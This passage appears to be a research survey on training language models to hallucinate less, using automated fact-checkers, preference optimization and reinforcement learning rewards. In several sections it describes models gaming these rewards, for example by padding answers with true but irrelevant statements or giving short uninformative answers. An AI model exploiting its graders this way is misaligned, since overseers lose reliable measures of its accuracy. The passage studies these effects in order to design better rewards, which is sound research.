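Careful checking is also slow. Liu and colleagues trained 34 annotators to check citations. The annotators agreed more than 82% of the time and took about four minutes per answer. For *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), 14 students checked whether documents contained the evidence needed to answer 1,005 difficult questions, and searched for any that was missing. They agreed over 80% of the time on average, but the work took more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question. At that rate, WebGPT's 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 8,600 hours, rather than roughly 3,600 at the actual average of ten minutes each.

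## Automated fact-checks as preference data for closed-book models

Careful fact-checking by people is slow and expensive, so researchers began using software instead in 2023. An automated fact-checker looks up sources while scoring an answer, but the closed-book model being trained has no access to them, unlike WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow.

### How an automated fact-checker scores an answer

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the design that most later fact-checkers follow. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, often within one sentence, so a single verdict on the whole answer would discard a lot of information. Their method has four steps:

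1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each contain one piece of information.
2. A retrieval program finds relevant passages in a trusted source, usually Wikipedia.
3. A second language model reads the passages and decides whether they support each atomic fact.
4. The program divides the number of supported facts by the total, which gives the answer's factual precision.

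*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a faulty biography that calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist born in Paris in 1951. A fact-checker would extract three claims, about the instrument, the city and the year. Ma is a cellist born in Paris in 1955, so only the city is right and the precision is 1/3. A biography that says only that Ma is a cellist born in Paris scores 2/2. One with nine correct claims out of ten scores 9/10 and ranks below the two-claim biography, although it contains more than four times as many correct facts.

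Min and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their score measures precision, not recall, and leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer. They recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. By default, it runs five searches per claim.

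### How often fact-checkers are wrong

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both systems with human judgments of 786 claims from generated biographies. Three people with full internet access checked each claim, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The table includes the team's own system, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

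| Fact-checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human fact-checking, so SAFE is roughly eight times cheaper. Professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, so SAFE is faster only if it checks many claims in parallel.

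Zhao and colleagues treated every disagreement as the software's mistake, but people make mistakes too. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) note in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that SAFE's developers found it sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators.

Many of FActScore's errors come from relying on a single Wikipedia page. When checking a biography of Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it. SAFE's searches often return duplicates, or short snippets without enough context. Errors can also arise before any search. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that splitting the same text into a different number of claims changes the score, and that altering a claim while extracting it can make an inaccurate answer look accurate. *ElementCheck* (2026) still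 calls reliable end-to-end fact-checking a formidable challenge.

Training on comparisons can tolerate many of these errors, because mistakes on individual claims partly cancel out. Suppose two answers make 20 claims each, with 12 true in one and 16 in the other. If the fact-checker is right about each claim 70% of the time, with independent errors, it ranks the better answer higher about 71% of the time. At 84% accuracy per claim, it does so about 88% of the time. Consistent errors don't cancel out, so a fact-checker that always rejects facts missing from a person's Wikipedia page will train the model to leave those facts out, even when they are true.

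The FActScore experiments also show how much evidence helps an automated evaluator. Human annotators found that Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies. ChatGPT, checking the same claims without sources, accepted 82.1%. Out of every 100 claims, it must have accepted at least 39.6 of the 57.5 that were unsupported, so its catch rate (the share of unsupported claims it rejected) was at most about 0.31. With retrieved passages it accepted 47.6%, so its catch rate could have been as high as 0.91. Both rates are upper limits because ChatGPT may also have rejected some supported claims.

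### Do search tools make AI judges more accurate?

Developers often use a language model as a judge to choose the better of two answers, as a rater would. To test whether search improves these choices, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write pairs of long factual answers and then inserted errors into one answer of each pair. A judge was right if it preferred the unaltered answer.

When simply asked which text was better, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time. Adding a fact-checking tool based on SAFE raised this to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, which asked it to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without the tool and 80% with it. Human annotators averaged 77% when they didn't call a tie.

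A better prompt therefore achieved most of what search did. GPT-4o's training had apparently given it many of the relevant facts, but it didn't use them when given the simple preference prompt. This result resembles that of the human raters who judged errors more severely after an explicit check, and it suggests that some evaluators miss errors for reasons other than lack of evidence.

However, the researchers had inserted these errors by hand, so the judge may have known the correct facts. A model's own errors are more likely to involve facts it doesn't know. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 judged 81% of its own answers to a set of questions correct without search and 64% with search, close to the 63% that were correct according to reference answers. Search probably matters most when the evaluator has the same knowledge gaps as the model it is judging.

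### Training on fact-checked pairs

Tian and colleagues used fact-checks to train the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 on writing biographies and answering medical questions. For each of 296 well-known people in the training set, the team sampled ten biographies and scored them with FActScore. They paired the biographies of each person and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs per person, so this gave up to 13,320 pairs in total. Six answers to each of 900 medical questions gave up to 13,500 more.

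The models learned from these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model without first training a reward model. For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] ).

Here w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that its starting version assigns to the same answer. The function σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

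The table shows the results for Llama 2 on 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training set. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's chatbot, trained on human preferences. The supervised version learned to imitate the sampled answers, good and bad, and was the starting point for DPO. The last row comes from a second experiment that used no outside sources.

| Version of Llama 2 | Biographies: correct / false claims | Biographies: error rate | Medical: correct / false claims | Medical: error rate |
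|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 25.2% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 36.4% |
| Supervised only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 29.9% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 36.5% |
| DPO on fact-checked pairs | 17.1 / 2.0 | 10.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 21.7% |
| DPO on the model's confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 15.4% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 29.6% |

DPO on fact-checked pairs gave an error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. But Meta trained Llama-2-Chat on different data and for much broader purposes. The supervised version is a better baseline, because the final model differs from it only in the added training on fact-checked pairs. The final model's biographies contained fewer than half as many false claims as the supervised version's, and 40% more correct ones.

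The training didn't teach the model these extra facts, because the people in the test never appeared in the preference pairs. Llama 2 must already have stored the facts and become more likely to state them. This is good evidence for part of the rater-limited hypothesis, namely that a better-informed evaluator can draw out knowledge a model already has.

Human evaluators also found an improvement when they checked Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. The error rate fell from 41.8% to 15.4% on biographies and from 33.8% to 16.2% on medical questions. For the trained model's biographies, though, FActScore gave an error rate of only 7.9%, about half of what the evaluators found.

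Tian and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-2-Chat, which tests whether fact-checks against sources can make a model more accurate after it has already had ordinary feedback training. The method helped on biographies, where false claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 and correct claims rose from 19.0 to 19.9. It did little on medical questions, where false claims fell from 5.5 to 5.3 and correct claims fell from 9.6 to 9.4.

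None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the evaluator's access to sources, because software also replaced the human raters and DPO removed the reward model. They lack a control in which human raters rank the same pairs without sources and a model is trained on those rankings with the same DPO method.

### Ranking answers by the model's own confidence

The second experiment comes closer to such a control, because its evaluator had no sources. Tian and colleagues again split each answer into claims, but had GPT-3.5 turn each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama 1 then answered the question 20 times, and software grouped the matching answers. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, so if 18 of the 20 were "cello", the claim would score 0.9. The team ranked the original answers by their average claim score instead of by FActScore,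 and kept the rest of the training the same.

This works to the extent that a model gives consistent answers about facts it has learned and varied answers otherwise. The measure is crude because the score depends on the size of the largest group of matching answers, not on whether those answers agree with the original claim. A biography that calls Ma a flutist would still score 0.9 for the instrument if Llama 1 usually answers "cello". The score therefore favours topics on which the model answers consistently more than claims that agree with its answers. A model can also give the same wrong answer 20 times, which would produce a high score.

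Even so, ranking by confidence achieved much of the improvement that fact-checked pairs did on biographies. The last column gives its reduction in the error rate as a share of theirs.

| Model and task | Supervised only | Confidence pairs | Fact-checked pairs | Share achieved without sources (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 43.2% | 21.7% | 18.8% | 88% |
| Llama 2, biographies | 29.9% | 15.4% | 10.5% | 75% |
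| Llama 1, medical | 37.0% | 35.8% | 29.3% | 16% |
| Llama 2, medical | 36.5% | 29.6% | 21.7% | 47% |

On biographies, outside sources mainly helped preserve correct claims. Both methods left Llama 2 with about two false claims per biography, but the fact-checked version made 17.1 correct claims and the confidence version made 11.3. On medical questions, using sources also removed many more false claims than using confidence did.

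These results complicate the rater-limited hypothesis. Ordinary raters may well have been unable to recognise many false claims, but an evaluator could recognise some of them without looking anything up, by testing whether the model answered consistently. For well-known people, then, the feedback lacked a signal aimed at accuracy, and much of that signal could have come from the model itself. For medical questions, lack of access to sources seems to have been a bigger limit. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a later method that also builds preference pairs from a model's consistency.

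### Preferring truer answers can increase hallucination

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that accurate preferences can make a model less accurate. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write some biographies from memory and others with retrieved Wikipedia passages. The biographies written with passages were more accurate, with a precision of 55.4% against 39.1%. They then trained closed-book models in several ways and counted the claims in the models' biographies of 183 other people.

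| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers written from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| The same, then DPO on answers from memory ranked by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| Imitating answers written with retrieval | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| The same, then DPO preferring answers written with retrieval to answers from memory | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

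Training the model to prefer the answers written with retrieval raised the number of false claims by almost half, even though those answers were more accurate. Lin and colleagues think this happened because the answers contained facts that the model didn't know. A closed-book model can learn to imitate their specific detail without being able to fill in the right details for someone new. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) similarly reports that training on facts a model knows well makes it more accurate, while training on facts it has barely stored makes it less accurate. So even if an evaluator always picks the truer answer, the model must also be able to produce true claims of the same kind from its own knowledge.

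This may also explain why ranking the model's own answers helped so little here. Precision in the second row is less than four percentage points higher than in the first, while a similar method improved the same size of Llama 2 by 19 points in Tian and colleagues' experiments. They used well-known people, whereas the FLAME test set deliberately included obscure ones. In Min and colleagues' human evaluations, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. The two projects also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

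FLAME itself is a training method for a general-purpose assistant, tested on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The ordinary version of the training begins with answers written by people. The model then samples answers to new requests, grades them for helpfulness without any sources, and learns from the resulting pairs by DPO. FLAME makes two changes for requests that call for facts. It replaces the human-written demonstrations with the model's own answers, and it adds pairs ranked by a fact-checker with access to Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues tested the changes separately and together, with these results on biographies:

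| Demonstrations for factual requests | Pairs used for DPO | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | None | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Written by people | Helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Written by people | Helpfulness and fact-checks | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Model's own answers | Helpfulness | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| Model's own answers | Helpfulness and fact-checks | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training for helpfulness added 3.5 correct and 8.2 false claims per biography, which fits the worry that uninformed feedback rewards detail regardless of accuracy. Adding fact-checked pairs removed 4.7 of the false claims, but changing the demonstrations removed 6.3 without any fact-checking. With the changed demonstrations, adding the fact-checked pairs removed only another 0.2 false claims, though it added 1.9 correct ones.

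These results support John Schulman's explanation that demonstrations of unfamiliar facts teach a model to make things up. For biographies, they also count against the hypothesis that raters' inability to check facts causes hallucination, because changing the demonstrations made a larger difference than giving the evaluator access to sources. On a broader set of factual requests, the fact-checked pairs still reduced the number of false claims from 28.8 to 25.5 after the demonstrations had changed.

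The fact-checker may have been too weak to show what good checking could do. Lin and colleagues compared its ranking of answers by number of errors with a human ranking and found a Kendall correlation of only 0.34. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings agreed on about 67% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The training pairs may have been easier to rank, because each consisted of the best and worst of four answers.

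### Fewer false claims, or just fewer claims?

A model can reduce its false claims by saying less, by dropping the claims most likely to be false, or by replacing them with true ones. The published counts give a rough idea of how much saying less contributed. If a model made 10% fewer claims at the same error rate, it would also make 10% fewer false claims. Any further drop must come from choosing claims better. The table applies this calculation to training on fact-checked pairs without helpfulness pairs.

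| Model and task | Correct claims | False claims | Share of the fall explained by fewer claims (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues: Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 | 41% |
| Tian and colleagues: Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | None; total claims rose |
| Tian and colleagues: Llama 1, medical | 10.8 → 10.9 | 6.3 → 4.5 | 34% |
| Tian and colleagues: Llama 2, medical | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 28% |
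| Lin and colleagues: Llama 2 70B, biographies | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 | 81% |
| Lin and colleagues: Llama 2 70B, factual requests | 16.7 → 17.5 | 29.0 → 19.0 | 58% |

In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, most of the fall came from better selection, as the model had evidently learned to leave out or replace the claims it was least likely to get right. It never made fewer correct claims than the supervised version. In the FLAME biographies, most of the fall came from making fewer claims, and some correct ones were lost too. Lin and colleagues observed that their final model still wrote detailed biographies of better-known people but wrote relatively short ones of obscure people such as the actor Marianne McAndrew, which is sensible when a model lacks the facts.

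Shortening a response can raise its precision as well as cut the number of claims, because models tend to state their most reliable facts first. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found a precision of 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. They attribute most of the decline to the model running out of facts it knows well. Some of what the calculation counts as better selection could therefore come from shortening, but four points across a fivefold change in length is small compared with the gains Tian and colleagues reported.

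Both projects used models that are now several generations old, and later tests of DPO on fact-checked pairs have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues included DPO as a baseline in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason before answering, then applied DPO using only pairs of similar length, so that the model couldn't improve its score just by writing less. Over the two stages, average precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7. But the answers became less useful, with an AI judge preferring them to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

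Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a smaller effect with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. DPO on pairs of answers of similar length lowered the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 53.4%. They think the gain was limited because the pairs all came from the original model, so they didn't reflect the errors the model made as training changed it. Reinforcement learning with fact-checks of the answers the model wrote during training lowered the share to 37.5%.

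### Reversing preferences for false answers

Another way to test the hypothesis is to correct ordinary preference data only where the preferred answer is false. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They started with about 80,000 comparisons made by people and AI judges, and had GPT-4o mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. Where the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two. Their version of DPO also required a larger difference in probability between the two answers when only one was factual.

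Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models tested. The corrected version of DPO produced less hallucination than ordinary DPO in all seven, and less than the original model in six. For Qwen2-7B, the share of answers with noticeable factual errors was 18.2% in the original model, 23.8% after ordinary DPO, and 8.2% after the corrected version.

This is some of the most direct evidence that mistaken preferences cause hallucination, because the corrected training targets those mistakes. The test is imperfect because the team also added answers with deliberately inserted errors and gave factual differences more weight, which would matter even if no evaluator had made a mistake. They report that swapping the preferences helped on its own, so those additions are less likely to explain the whole gain. GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so some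 of the improvement may reflect errors it failed to detect, although accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions also rose. GPT-4o mini apparently labelled the answers from memory, without search, so the false answers it caught were ones an evaluator could recognise without evidence.

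## Fact-check scores as a reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a fact-checker scores new answers as the model writes them during training, so the feedback reflects the model's current errors. Preference pairs, by contrast, consist of answers that the model wrote before training began. Two projects from 2025 used fact-check scores as a reward in GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

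Reinforcement learning also lets the model exploit the checker. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains something that the checker overrates. In a fixed set of pairs, that answer affects training a few times at most. In reinforcement learning, its high score makes similar answers more common, and those get high scores too, so the checker's flaw can end up shaping most of the model's new answers.

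*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen and colleagues at Meta, used a graded score as the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by a different Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington, used a reward of one or zero. Both projects trained closed-book models and gave search results only to the checker.

### Reasoning models made more unsupported claims

The Meta team first tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. On questions that call for long answers, search results supported 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The gap was larger between QwQ-32B (38.3%) and Qwen 2.5 32B (51.4%). The team suspects that developers focused these models' reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming and neglected factual accuracy.

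When GPT-4o compared the answers for overall quality, it still preferred QwQ's 68% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 55% of the time. Using those verdicts as a reward would have favoured the less accurate model. The preferred answers may have been better in other ways, but if the rater-limited hypothesis is right, we would expect an evaluator without sources to behave this way.

### A graded reward

Meta's reward uses VeriScore, a fact-checker that Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024). Like SAFE, VeriScore checks claims against Google results, but it extracts only claims that a search could settle, skipping advice, opinions and fiction. A claim it marks "unsupported" may still be true. When people checked 320 claims against the search results, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. The original program took about two minutes per answer, too slow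 for scoring fresh answers throughout training, so Meta ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Any other answer scores

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

Here T is the number of claims and F is the number that VeriScore marks as supported. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ weight the last two.

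Plain precision, F / T, encourages short answers because one correct claim scores as well as fifty. Adding 1 to the denominator gives an answer with one correct claim 0.50 and an answer with fifty 0.98. If VeriScore would support a further claim with probability s, adding that claim changes the first term on average from F / (T + 1) to (F + s) / (T + 2), which is higher only when s is greater than F / (T + 1). For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, another claim therefore raises this term on average only if s is above 0.73. Including the detail term at λ = 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 0.65.

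Obviously true statements pass any such threshold, even when they have little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the Meta team asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term should lower the reward for that kind of answer.

### What the graded reward achieved

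The team first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
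| LongFact | Detailed questions on many topics | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | Requests for information | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | Factual requests from users | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | Difficult questions checked by people | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
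| FactBench-Hard | Chat requests that tend to cause hallucination | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average | | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, while supported claims increased. By the calculation used earlier for preference training, writing fewer claims explains only about a quarter of that fall. These figures suggest that the model had already learned many facts that its earlier training hadn't led it to state.

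The Factory-Hard result calls for caution. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached a precision of only 22.3% on this benchmark, with 10.9 supported claims per answer. A closed-book model about one-eightieth the size almost certainly doesn't know more of the answers. It may have learned to state safer facts related to the topic, which would also explain why GPT-4o slightly preferred the original model's answers there.

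Meta's tests of the separate terms point the same way.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
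| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the best factual scores gave the least useful answers. The team found that this version padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant. Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers here, presumably because of the extra 1 in the denominator. The team's main model leaves out the detail term.

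Reinforcement learning barely improved on DPO's 67.8% precision. Its advantage was in usefulness, since GPT-4o had preferred the DPO model only 37.8% of the time. The relevance term may explain most of that advantage, because the team had chosen the DPO pairs by precision and length.

Meta trained with its fast version of VeriScore, which runs on a large Llama model, and tested with the original, which uses other language models. Using different models guards against the quirks of any one model. But both versions search Google and count any supported claim, relevant or not, so a weakness in that shared design would inflate both scores. The team did not have people check the results, citing the cost.

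### All or nothing

The Washington team's checker reads the whole answer alongside passages from web pages. The answer earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts the passages, and 0 otherwise. Claims that the passages don't mention count as correct, as does "I don't know". Training then maximises

(expected reward) − β × (drift from the original model),

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty.

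Without the penalty, this reward would favour saying nothing, because adding a claim can only lower the chance of passing. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the passages, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time. In the earlier threshold formula, abstaining earns a = 1, so it beats any claim that the checker might reject.

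The drift penalty encourages the model to keep answering. In theory, the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty's weight, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. All passing answers have the same r, so their relative probabilities don't change. The ideal result is therefore close to the original model with its failing answers filtered out.

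A graded reward favors even small improvements in score. With β = 0.001, raising an answer's score from 0.80 to 0.81 ideally multiplies its odds by e^10, or about 22,000, even if the improvement comes from one irrelevant fact. Real training stops far short of this ideal, but the calculation shows why a graded reward encourages padding, which gains nothing under a yes-or-no reward. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, calls this padding "redundancy-induced dilution". If two of an answer's ten claims are wrong, adding ten truisms halves the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting either error. The report's remedy is to weight each error by the importance of the claim.

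### Results of the yes-or-no reward

The Washington team trained Qwen3-8B with three different rewards: a language model's grade of overall quality from 0 to 10, a VeriScore reward, and the yes-or-no reward. WildHallucinations contains questions about people, places and other things, many of them obscure, that real users had mentioned. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, adjusted for length.

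| Reward | Unsupported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality grade | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Yes or no | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The quality grade made hallucination worse, while both rewards based on retrieved documents reduced it by more than 20 percentage points on average. The model and training method were the same throughout, and the evaluator was always software. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for the rater-limited hypothesis, but the rewards also differed in what they measured, because the quality judge did not grade factual accuracy alone. In one of the team's examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's grade by only 0.1. The judge may have missed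 the error or given more weight to detail.

Training with the yes-or-no reward cut the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6 but kept most of the correct ones. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, whereas cutting claims at random would have left about 4.0 correct claims. False or unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain. It declined 55.2% of questions in PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the PopQA questions it did attempt, accuracy rose to 40.2%, up from 22.3% before training. The equivalent figure for GPQA was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. But the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was almost the same as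 before training, so training hadn't erased the facts.

Scores on mathematics, reasoning and programming also held steady. The team stopped training if any skill score dropped by more than 10%, so the results partly reflect which version of the model it kept.

During training, Qwen3-32B checked for contradictions, whereas in the test, GPT-4.1 models checked whether documents supported each claim. Changing both the model and the criterion makes this a stronger check against overfitting than Meta's. The reward worked surprisingly well, if only a little so, given that a checker that ignores missing evidence should let many invented claims through. In the human check by Song and colleagues, the search results failed to support 144 claims but contradicted only 9 of them, although many of the others may have been true. Perhaps the model learned to drop doubtful claims in general because it couldn't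 predict which ones the passages would contradict.

### How much does the yes-or-no form matter?

The Washington team argues that its reward resists exploitation because it is yes-or-no, but its own tests suggest that this form alone isn't enough. When the team turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward that passed any answer with a precision above 0.5, the answers still became less useful. A graded score that counted only contradictions led the model to make true but less relevant statements. When the same checker graded the whole answer from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the checker scored highly. Only a reward that judged the whole answer and gave it one or zero avoided these problems.

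The comparison with Meta's reward may be unfair, because the Washington team describes its VeriScore reward without mentioning a relevance term. Meta's model gave less useful answers without that term, so part of the fall from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval may come from leaving it out.

The weight of the drift penalty, β, also needs careful setting. In one test with β = 0.001, the model exploited the yes-or-no reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The team still used 0.001 for its main 8-billion-parameter model, so the safe value seems to vary. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites a finding that such penalties fail when a reward occasionally overrates answers by a huge margin. A reward of one or zero can't overrate an answer by that much, but the paper also reports that common defences against exploitation tend only to move the exploitation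 elsewhere.

A stricter yes-or-no reward had worse side effects. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 only to answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentence. They measured coverage with a checklist of the points that a good answer to each question should include. Only some of their test questions came with documents.

| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer |
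|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, strict yes or no | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, original | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, strict yes or no | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |

The strict reward roughly doubled the share of clean answers, partly because the models left out information the user needed. The Washington study's milder result may be partly due to its more lenient treatment of missing evidence. The checklist reward, which rewarded completeness without checking support, increased the number of claims by more than 75% in both models and left fewer answers free of errors. The best compromise combined the checklist with a separate bonus for a clean answer and a small one for relevance.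 It raised both the share of clean answers and coverage above their original levels in both models.

### Later tests found much smaller gains

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained five models with each of the two rewards as baselines for their own method. They tested all the models with VeriScore running on GPT-5. Each cell below gives average precision, then average recall. Recall here is the number of supported claims as a share of a typical number for that benchmark, capped at 100%.

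| Model | Original | Graded reward | Yes-or-no reward | Luo and colleagues' first-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 | 55.5 / 73.4 | 54.9 / 73.2 | 64.1 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 | 60.3 / 78.0 | 62.7 / 76.2 | 70.8 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 | 64.9 / 81.1 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 72.5 / 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 / 63.2 | 54.4 / 73.5 | 54.6 / 74.8 | 65.3 / 69.2 |
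| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 / 67.7 | 63.0 / 80.6 | 62.6 / 81.0 | 70.4 / 79.0 |

Neither reward raised precision by more than 2.5 points. The Llama models gave many more supported facts, but the number of unsupported ones grew at least as fast.

This conflicts sharply with the original results. Both teams tested Qwen3-8B on biographies, but with the yes-or-no reward, precision rose by about 30 points in the Washington team's test and fell by one point in Luo and colleagues' test. A different checker could hardly explain such a large gap, so the training probably differed. Luo and colleagues don't report how long they trained these baselines, and researchers often tune a rival method less carefully than their own. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the gains may be hard to reproduce, but they don't show that the rewards fail when well tuned.

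The method that did better also depends on fact-checks. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer, keeping what came from reliable steps, and the model learned to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer. Precision rose by 8 to 11 points in every model, though recall fell somewhat in the three Qwen models. VeriScore provided both the training labels and the test scores, so some of that gain may be specific to VeriScore. Even so, fact-checks based on the same kind of evidence had very different effects depending on how they were used in training.

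In the newest replication, Amatya and colleagues reran Meta's method for a short time, training only a small set of added parameters. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on factual requests, while the number of supported claims fell slightly. The reward hardly rose during the run, so the model had learned little of the rewarded behavior.

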